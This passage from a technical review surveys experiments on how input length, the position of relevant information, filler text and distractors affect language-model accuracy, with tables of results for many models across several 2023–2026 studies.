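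These trials covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens, a narrow range for detecting an effect of length. But the gap persisted from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens on the two models Liu tested over that full range. In those tests, attention mass explained about a third of the variance, and length explained 2% to 3%.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short input, and then rose steeply. The threshold differed between models, and the slope of the relation varied from 1.4 to 4.0, so a curve fitted to one model would give wrong predictions for another.

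Attention mass explained much less of the variance, only 2% to 10%, when the input contained no contradiction, partly because there was little loss to explain. Liu did not alter the attention mass to see whether the answers changed, so the correlation doesn't show that low attention causes the failures.

### The dispute over masking

Masking may not isolate the effect of length as cleanly as it appears to. The model cannot attend to the filler, but the question still comes 30,000 positions after the evidence, with nothing visible in between. Such a gap rarely if ever occurs in training, where ordinary text fills the space between distant tokens. Because attention scores in these models depend on distance, a large empty gap might disrupt them in a way that real text would not.

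Liu's needle test supports this objection. Masking neutral filler cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 93% at 8,000 tokens, 73% at 24,000 and 52% at 32,000. Accuracy barely fell when the same filler was visible at the same length and distance, so length does not explain the drop from masking in this task. The drop was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Liu also repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens, so the original result was not a fluke of one model. Whether visible text of that length would do the same harm is unknown, because Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

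| Filler | MMLU accuracy | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 1 |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% | 1.04 |
| Masked neutral text | 53.9% | 1.13 |
| Visible spaces | 36.0% | 1.56 |

The objection to masking does not apply to the results with visible filler. Adding spaces lowers MMLU scores in both studies, and Du and colleagues found that it also hurts performance in mathematics and programming. Liu accepts that length may hurt reasoning even if it barely harms retrieval. Still, thousands of consecutive spaces are probably also rare in training. In Liu's test, they did no harm at 2,048 tokens but lowered the score by 23 points at 4,096, which looks more like a failure on unfamiliar input than an effect that grows steadily with length.

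The best remaining evidence for a pure length effect may be the oldest, from Levy and colleagues. Their copied paragraphs were visible, relevant and made of ordinary prose, and accuracy still fell. But their models date from late 2023, and their inputs stopped at 3,000 tokens. Du and colleagues tested only one larger model with ordinary text, GPT-4o, and they did so in the RULER tasks, where the added documents could distract the model as well as lengthen the input. Liu tested no model above 7 billion parameters. These results don't show how 500,000 tokens of ordinary text would affect a model released in late 2026.

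### Stable averages and unstable answers

Experiments on larger models from 2026 fill part of this gap. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models, mostly with reasoning switched off. The average effect was usually small. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, depending on the benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy barely changed on three benchmarks but fell 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, an error ratio of 0.80.

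Accuracy on individual questions changed more than these averages suggest, in both directions. The researchers asked each question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it, and subtracted the differences that chance alone would produce. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points for GPT-5.5, 26 for GPT-5.4 and 47 for Mistral Large 3. Gains on other questions offset much of these losses. The average correlation between models in which questions were affected was zero, so knowing that filler makes a question harder for one model doesn't help predict whether it will for another.

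The length of the added text played a modest role in these changes. Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to change some answers. On each model's worst-affected questions, the damage stopped growing at 100 tokens for GPT-5.5 but kept growing up to 10,000 for GPT-5.4. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that extending irrelevant text before a question beyond about 50 tokens did no further harm to the correct answer's score. When the effect levels off this early, the presence of extra text seems to matter more than its length.

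Other models do deteriorate at particular lengths. According to *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), an unfavourable position in neutral prose lowered a Qwen model's score by only 4 points at 8,000 tokens but by 29 at 32,000, while three other models stayed within 4 points up to 64,000. The type of added text can matter as well. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested four types of padding in a Korean spelling test and found that some models were especially sensitive to English text, though length was not a general obstacle.

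Filler can even improve accuracy. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without meaningless tokens before the answer. But *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, adding filler such as "1 2 3" after the problem raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. The extra tokens apparently let the model do more computation before it answers.

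### Shorter reasoning in thinking mode

Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and the GPQA science questions. The prompt labelled the plays as old data, and the models were in thinking mode. The error ratios are calculated from the reported accuracies.

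| Model | Mathematics, without and with filler | Error ratio | Science, without and with filler | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5%, 67.8% | 1.26 | 85.1%, 82.1% | 1.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7%, 67.0% | 1.21 | 84.1%, 82.6% | 1.09 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8%, 64.0% | 1.37 | 78.3%, 57.6% | 1.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8%, 80.3% | 1.15 | 89.6%, 89.6% | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8%, 70.8% | 1.16 | 81.6%, 78.0% | 1.20 |

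Most of these ratios are far below those for the small models in Du and colleagues' experiment, even though the filler was twice as long. Differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, whose errors nearly doubled on the science questions and rose by about a third on the mathematics problems. The ratio for a single model can therefore differ considerably between two kinds of difficult question.

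All five models wrote less reasoning when the plays were present. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote 51% less and Gemini 3 Flash 14% less. Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner, and most of the reduction came from less checking afterwards. The researchers then took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler and in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of filler.

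Less checking is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text until its reasoning was almost as long with filler as without it. Its accuracy on an easier set of mathematics problems still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

### Length and the amount of work

In ordinary use, a longer input often gives the model more to do. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They kept only items that every model classified correctly when given one at a time. Success rates still declined as the lists grew, dropped clearly above 200 items, and fell below 20% at 2,000.

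To separate length from the number of items, the researchers added repeated neutral sentences to each item, raising the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates for a given number of items stayed broadly the same. The correlation between input length and success was −0.37 overall but almost disappeared among inputs with equal numbers of items. The longest lists are a weak test because their success rates were already near zero, but the result also held for shorter lists on which the models usually succeeded. A length multiplier derived from lists of different sizes would therefore mostly measure the effect of the number of items.

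## Experiments that move the relevant information

Other experiments keep the input length fixed and move the relevant passage. The first of them suggested that models make less use of information in the middle of their input, but later results vary so much with the model, the task and the surrounding text that this pattern is a poor guide to any particular case.

### Twenty passages and one answer

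The rule comes from Nelson Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. The model received each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which was supposed to contain the answer. The others were distractors, chosen by a search system as the passages that best matched the question without containing the answer. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens. The question always came last, and only the passage with the answer moved.

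The table shows accuracy with 20 passages, alongside accuracy with no passages and with the right passage alone.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
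| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% | 81.9% |

Even in the original experiment, the size and shape of the effect depended on the model. GPT-3.5 lost 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, an error ratio of 1.9. With the answer in the tenth passage, it did worse than when it had no passages and had to answer from memory. This well-known result holds only for GPT-3.5; the other three models did better with the passages than without them, wherever the answer was. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B had gaps of only 4 to 5 points between their best and worst positions, an error ratio of about 1.1, and LongChat barely recovered as the answer moved towards the end.

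Position mattered more than the number of passages. A version of GPT-3.5 with a larger context window scored 88.6% when given only the passage containing the answer. When that passage came first among several, the model scored 76.9% with 10 passages and 73.4% with 30, so most of the harm from extra passages seems to come from the first few added. Ghaffari and colleagues repeated the comparison of 10 to 30 passages on one model with 40 questions and also found no steady decline.

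Nelson Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the position effect. Replacing the distractors with random passages raised accuracy, but the effect remained. It also remained when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. GPT-4 scored higher than the other models on a sample of 500 questions, but its accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve. The smallest Llama-2 model was more accurate only when the relevant information was near the end of the context, while the two larger ones were more accurate when it was near either end.

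A second test used pairs of random identifiers instead of natural language. The model received up to 300 pairs and had to return the partner of a requested identifier. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was in the worst position, while Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every position. Stating the requested identifier before the list as well as after it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 100%. Because of the causal mask, the model can use the request while processing the pairs only if the request comes first. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, so a fix that works for one lookup task may not work for another.

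### The same design on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, applied the 20-passage design to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and others ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They used 500 questions in each of four languages and placed the right passage first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst positions, with thinking mode off.

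| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the curves were still U-shaped, but much shallower than GPT-3.5's. Some of the smaller gaps between a model's best and worst scores may be partly or wholly due to chance, because five scores will usually differ even if position has no effect. If a model's true accuracy were 80% at every position and its answers were independent, the gap would average about 4 points with 500 questions. Chance has less effect here because each model answered the same questions at every position, but a 2-point gap is still weak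 evidence of position bias.

The improvement since 2023 is also partly due to an easier test. Li and colleagues drew the other 19 passages at random from the dataset instead of searching for close matches, which makes the right passage easier to recognise. Newer models can therefore find an answer in any position among mostly unrelated passages, but these results don't show how well they would do with the harder distractors used in 2023.

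### The order of answer options

Position bias also occurs in inputs far too short to cause context rot. Li and colleagues took about 14,000 four-option English questions from MMLU and put the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, then at C, then at D. A model whose answers don't depend on position should score the same each time.

When the models had to answer immediately with a letter, the gap between their scores for the best and worst letter of the correct answer ranged from 1.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 15.3 for Qwen3-1.7B. Adding five solved examples to the prompt widened some gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap grew to 10.1 points, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the correct answer was B than when it was A. Part of the bias can therefore come from the prompt, for example if the correct answers in the examples are unevenly spread over the letters.

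The instruction "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap in English to between 1.5 and 5.1 points. With the same instruction, the gaps were much larger in the other languages, which had 1,425 questions each.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
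| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The researchers conclude that larger models have less position bias. This is true on average, but size does not reliably predict the bias in a given case. GPT-5.2 has the largest gap of the eight models in Chinese. Qwen3-32B has almost no gap in Chinese and Japanese but a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. In English, when models replied with only a letter and saw no examples, DeepSeek-V4 (8.1 points) and Qwen3-235B (12.1) had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B (6.6). Samples of this size could produce a gap of 2 or 3 points by chance, but not one of 20.

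Thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across option letters and passage positions. To find out why, the researchers examined 65 passage questions that the model answered correctly at more positions in thinking mode than without it. Without thinking mode, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of these questions and had not picked out the most relevant passage in 28%. The remaining cases had no clear explanation. DeepSeek-V4 had little bias across option letters even without thinking mode, and turning it on lowered the model's multiple-choice scores. The paper describes thinking models as "nearly immune" to position bias, but the researchers tested thinking mode only on these two models, both from DeepSeek.

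### A task in the middle of other tasks

In the tests with passages, only the evidence moves and the question stays at the end. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, by Chuyifei Zhang and colleagues, tests the effect of moving the question. The researchers placed a GSM8K mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input. They tested both positions at three lengths (8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens) and with three kinds of filler: other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, and neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news. None of the 11 long-input benchmarks they reviewed controls position, length and filler together for reasoning tasks.

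The experiment tested nine models with 50 problems in each condition. The table shows accuracy when the filler consisted of solved problems, first with the test problem at the end and then with it in the middle.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90%, 4% | 86%, 2% | 94%, 0% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96%, 84% | 98%, 74% | 96%, 8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98%, 90% | 100%, 84% | 100%, 68% |
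| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 92%, 80% | 90%, 70% | 90%, 56% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98%, 98% | 96%, 98% | 96%, 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94%, 94% | 96%, 96% | 98%, 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100%, 98% | 100%, 98% | 100%, 96% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94%, 98% | 96%, 96% | 98%, 92% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96%, 98% | 98%, 96% | 94%, 96% |

Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12, 24 and 88 points as the input grew, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which ran in thinking mode, lost none at any length. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 100% throughout when the question came last, so a test that always puts it there would have shown almost none of these differences.

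With 50 problems per condition, only the largest losses are statistically clear. Six of the 27 differences were significant after correction for the number of comparisons: all three for Qwen, and the differences at 64,000 tokens for both MiMo models and GLM-4.7-FlashX. A second random sample confirmed that MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy collapsed when the relevant information was in the middle of a 64,000-token context. Its accuracy was 12%, compared with 8% in the first sample.

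### Unanswered questions as filler

Removing the solutions from the filler changed which models failed. The next table has the same layout. Qwen's figures at 8,000 tokens come from a supplementary analysis of its errors.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91%, 37% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 4% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98%, 22% | 96%, 76% | 98%, 4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100%, 44% | 94%, 50% | 84%, 30% |
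| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90%, 64% | 90%, 60% | 82%, 34% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100%, 64% | 100%, 60% | 100%, 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94%, 80% | 98%, 84% | 98%, 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100%, 68% | 100%, 84% | 100%, 82% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94%, 40% | 96%, 54% | 96%, 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98%, 78% | 98%, 60% | 98%, 64% |

Every model now did worse in the middle, including those that had shown no drop there among solved problems. GLM-5.1, which had previously lost nothing, lost 36 to 50 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 14 to 22 points, although the figure at the longest input is uncertain because the model's accuracy in the middle was 76% in one sample and 90% in another.

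The losses no longer grew steadily with length either. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 76 points at 8,000 tokens, 20 at 32,000 and 94 at 64,000. Kimi k2.5 lost less as the input grew, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost most at the shortest length. Interpolating between MiMo-v2-Flash's losses at 8,000 and 64,000 tokens would have given an estimate of about 80 points at 32,000 tokens, four times the actual loss.

In many of these failures, the models appear to have answered a filler problem instead of the one they were given. Across the five older models and both kinds of mathematical filler, 76% of errors matched the correct answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are mostly small whole numbers, and longer inputs contain more answers to match. But coincidence can't explain Qwen's results at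 8,000 tokens with solved filler, where every error in the middle position matched the answer to the last problem in the input. Qwen had apparently answered that problem because it was nearest. Unsolved filler contained no answers to copy, so a match there usually means that the model solved a filler problem.

Some errors remain unexplained. At 64,000 tokens with solved filler, only 55% of GLM-4.7-FlashX's errors when the relevant information was in the middle matched a filler answer, compared with 98% for Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash.

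### Repeating the problem

Chuyifei Zhang and colleagues also left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models within 4 points of their normal accuracy with the problem at the end. At 64,000 tokens with solved filler, MiMo-v2-Flash recovered from 8% to 96%, but Qwen reached only 84% and GLM-4.7-FlashX 78%, both about 10 points below their normal scores. The models could evidently solve the problems. However, the test doesn't isolate position as the cause of the failures, because the copy makes the problem both more recent and more noticeable.

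Placing both copies in the middle is more informative because it repeats the problem without putting it last. Among unsolved problems, this raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%, probably because repetition marked the problem as the one to solve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved only from 68% to 72%. Among solved problems, repetition did not help Qwen.

The researchers repeated the comparison on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with solved problems as filler and 8,000 tokens of input. All nine models did worse in the middle of the input, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's loss was clearly larger than chance would explain. A newer version of a model can look more robust than its predecessor on one task and less robust on another. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 22 points on ARC-Challenge and its predecessor MiMo-v2-Flash lost 6, but on the mathematics problems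 at the same length the newer model lost slightly less.

Models sometimes lost accuracy even when the question came at the end of the context. Three models scored 28 to 46 points lower on ARC-Challenge when the filler before the question consisted of unanswered questions than when there was no filler.

### Looking up a fact and picking out the task

The two 2026 studies' results for the same models seem to conflict. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 2.7 points in English when Li and colleagues moved a passage, but lost 16 to 32 points when Chuyifei Zhang and colleagues moved a problem among unanswered ones. The experiments differ in the task and in the text around the relevant information.

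In a fact-lookup task, the question comes last, so the model can compare every passage with it. When the question is in the middle of the input, the model must first identify it, which is easy if the surrounding text is an encyclopedia article but hard if it consists of dozens of similar problems. A model that misses the right passage in a lookup task may still answer from memory, but one that chooses the wrong problem will almost certainly give a wrong answer.

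The results with neutral filler suggest that the surroundings matter more than the type of task. Most of the older models did about as well in the middle of neutral prose as at its end, though Qwen was the main exception at longer lengths. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points among solved problems but gained 2 in neutral prose. So moving a task into the middle does little harm to most of these models when the task stands out. Neither study moved a fact among near-identical documents, so they don't show whether lookups also become fragile in such surroundings.

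Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found that the influence of each position in ten-word inputs barely changed from one text to another, even when they scrambled the words. A model's internal bias toward certain positions may therefore be fairly stable, while the errors this bias causes depend on how hard the relevant text is to recognise.

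The studies also lead to different conclusions about thinking mode. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 still lost 16 to 56 points among unanswered questions with thinking switched on. GLM-5.1 lost 36 to 50 with thinking switched off. Extended reasoning seems to help a model compare passages when the question is clear, but it does not reliably prevent the model from answering the wrong question.

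### Length as a share of the window

Experiments before 2026 had already produced conflicting results on whether models do worse when the relevant text is in the middle of the input. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* that the answer depends on how full the context window is. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, using inputs that filled between 6% and 100% of each model's window. The relevant text was at the beginning, middle or end of the input. The tasks were true-or-false questions like those Levy and colleagues had used.

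They measured the weakness of the middle as:

middle weakness = (accuracy at start − accuracy in middle) + (accuracy at end − accuracy in middle)

The measure counts as zero unless both differences are positive. On average, it was largest when the input filled a quarter to two fifths of the window, and it fell sharply once the input filled more than half. It fell because accuracy at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below, not because accuracy in the middle improved. Accuracy at the end held up. In a full window, the models tended to do better the closer the relevant text was to the end.

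Putting important material first could therefore help with a short input and hurt with a long one. But the share of the window filled doesn't predict how large the effect will be. Twenty short passages fill only a small part of GPT-5.2's window, so this account predicts a clear weakness in the middle, but Li and colleagues found almost none. Position also can't matter much when a task is easy. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 almost always find a single planted fact, even in a full window. Veseli and colleagues tested no model with a window near a million tokens, so the halfway point is untested at that scale.

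Veseli and colleagues also asked a simpler question about each text, which required only one of the facts needed for the reasoning question. Depending on the model, accuracy on the reasoning question was 72% to 82% when the model got the simpler question right, and 35% to 52%, no better than guessing, when it got the simpler question wrong. Accuracy on the reasoning question also varied much less with position across the texts where the model got the simpler question right. The position bias in reasoning therefore seems to come largely from failures to find the facts. However, the two questions were separate prompts, so a model that answered the simpler one correctly may still have missed the fact when answering the reasoning question.

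### Models with opposite preferences

The best position for relevant information can differ between models. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 2,000 questions in each of five languages, with one relevant passage placed among random ones. Llama scored highest in every language when the relevant passage came first, while Qwen usually did best when it came last. In Hindi, moving the passage from first to last lowered Llama's score by 8.5 points and raised Qwen's by 2.4.

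Telling the models which passage was relevant did not solve the problem. The researchers scored the relevant passage 1 and every other passage 0, and explained the scores in the prompt. Llama's average accuracy in German, Hindi and Vietnamese fell from 68.7% without the scores to 61.9% with them.

Commercial models also differ in how much position affects them. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on logical inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the input and recovered towards the end. GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% at the exact midpoint, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed largely stable. *MMLongCite* (2025), which tests models on inputs that contain images, found that the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B cited its evidence 6.4 points less accurately when the relevant image was in the middle, and that Gemini 3 Pro declined less.

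A model's preference for information in certain positions can also change with training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* reports that further training on long texts reduced Hunyuan-A13B's weakness on information in the middle of its context. A correction for position would therefore need a new measurement for each model, version and language.

### Position in working retrieval systems

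Many products search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the user's question. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) examined whether position matters in these systems, where the relevant passage may be missing or appear several times.

The first experiment was a controlled test with five passages. When the other four passages were only weakly distracting, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% with the relevant passage second to 82.7% with it last. One strongly distracting passage lowered accuracy by about 6 points when it was third, more than any change in the relevant passage's position did. The distracting passage misled the model more often at the beginning or end than in the middle, so a misleading passage has more effect in the same positions as a relevant one.

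The researchers then took the top five passages from real searches and arranged them in several orders. Some orders put the highest-ranked passages in the positions the model was biased towards, and others kept likely distractors out of those positions. None of the orders differed significantly from random shuffling.

| Model | Search order | Reversed | Random | Best matches in favoured positions | Distractors in weak positions |
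|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

Search engines rank passages by how well they match the question, and strong distractors match it well. With the better search methods, more than 60% of questions had at least one strong distractor among the top ten passages. An order that favours the top results therefore favours both the right passage and the most misleading distractors, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

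The cancellation depends on what the search returns, so it may not occur in a system that receives text in a fixed order, such as one that reads contracts whose exceptions are always in an appendix. Cuconasu and colleagues also tested only factual questions with five or ten passages. For search-based systems that handle similar questions and numbers of passages, their results suggest that an analyst can ignore position when estimating the average error rate, provided the test inputs come from the same search engine as the real ones.

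## Experiments that add competing or misleading material

Several models that could solve a problem in the middle of neutral prose failed when other problems surrounded it. Surrounding text can compete with the relevant passage in several ways. Suppose again that the relevant sentence says the gallery's spare key is in the blue teapot. An irrelevant but plausible sentence might give the gallery's opening hours. A near-copy might say where the studio's spare key is. An outdated note, written before someone moved the gallery's spare key, might say it is in a desk drawer. The model might also have to find the one document that answers the question among thousands about keys and galleries.

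A careful reader could set aside the opening hours and the near-copy more easily than the outdated note. The opening hours don't answer the question and the near-copy answers a different one, but the outdated note answers the question incorrectly.

### Irrelevant sentences and missing word matches

In an early experiment, described in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Freda Shi and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and models solved far fewer of them. One sentence hardly lengthens a problem, so its content is a more likely cause of the drop than the added length.

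*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) made the needle test harder without adding distractors, by removing the words that the question and the planted sentence usually share. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the planted sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. Accuracy dropped considerably as inputs grew longer. Without shared words, the planted sentence probably outscores the filler by a smaller margin, so ordinary text competes with it more strongly.

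### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how similarity and distractors affect 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly, because it sells retrieval software, which shortens inputs by selecting relevant passages. But it has published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

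The researchers planted a sentence in Paul Graham's essays or in research papers, using eight input lengths and 11 positions. For each collection, they wrote one question and eight alternative sentences that answer it, with varying similarity to the question. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Accuracy fell faster with length when the sentence was less similar to the question, although the better models found even these sentences in short inputs. Position made no notable difference. With only eight sentences per question, other differences between the sentences could explain part of the effect of similarity.

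In the distractor test, one question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The four distractors gave a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, advice from high school, and advice the author no longer considered the best. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these losses grew with input length. In one combination of text and question, one distractor lowered accuracy more than the others, and two appeared most often in wrong answers. Counting distractors therefore misses much of the variation in their effects, even when they were all written for the same purpose.

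When they failed, Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a distractor's answer with confidence. The two responses lower accuracy equally, but a user is more likely to notice a missing answer than a wrong one.

The surrounding text had effects that similarity does not explain. Among the essays, sentences about writing were harder to find than sentences about research. Among the research papers, the planted sentence's topic hardly mattered, although the similarity gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences was larger there (0.65 against 0.39, compared with 0.53 against 0.37 among the essays). Shuffling the surrounding sentences improved performance in all 18 models. This was surprising because a planted sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma offers no firm explanation. Real documents are coherent, so a needle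 test on shuffled text may overstate how well a model will do on them.

Chroma also asked 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did much better when given only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens) than when given the full history (about 113,000 tokens). Thinking mode improved both scores, but the full-history scores remained lower. The full histories contain both distractors and irrelevant text, so this test does not separate the effects of that material from the effect of length.

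### Copying repeated words

In Chroma's simplest task, models had to copy a text of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word, such as "apple", except for a single different word, such as "apples". Copies became less accurate as the text grew, and models placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the start.

The decline was not always steady. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words for texts of 50 to 250 words, came closest to the right number at about 500, and wrote too few for longer texts. Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the text when it reached about 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote instead that it needed a break and might go to the beach.

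The scores leave out replies in which the model did not attempt the task, including 2.9% of Claude Opus 4's and 4.2% of Qwen3-8B's, so they overstate how reliably these models would do it. The output is also as long as the input, so the task tests long writing as much as long reading.

### Outdated values of the same item

In psychology, proactive interference occurs when something learned earlier disrupts recall of something learned later. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it. Each model read a mixed stream of updates to 46 keys, which were category names such as "visual art" and "tools". Each update gave one key a new value, such as "hammer". The model then had to give the latest value of every key. Unlike the contradictory codes in Yinuo Liu's needle test, these updates can be reconciled, because the instructions specify which value counts.

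The number of updates per key ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy followed roughly this pattern:

accuracy ≈ a − b ln(number of updates per key)

Here a and b are constants that differ between models. Each doubling of the number of updates lowers accuracy by about the same number of points, so going from 3 updates to 6 lowers it about as much as going from 200 to 400. The error rate, however, grows by a different factor each time. If each doubling lowered accuracy by 10 points, the error rate might rise from 5% to 15% and then to 25%. The first doubling would triple the error rate, and the second would raise it by two thirds.

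Medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy, but all but one fell to zero at 400 updates. The largest models kept relatively high accuracy. Among 30 open models, model size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not. Instructions to forget or ignore earlier values helped only slightly.

The order of the updates changed the shape of the decline. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of mixing them, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a number of updates that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. A curve fitted to one arrangement would therefore give badly wrong estimates for the other.

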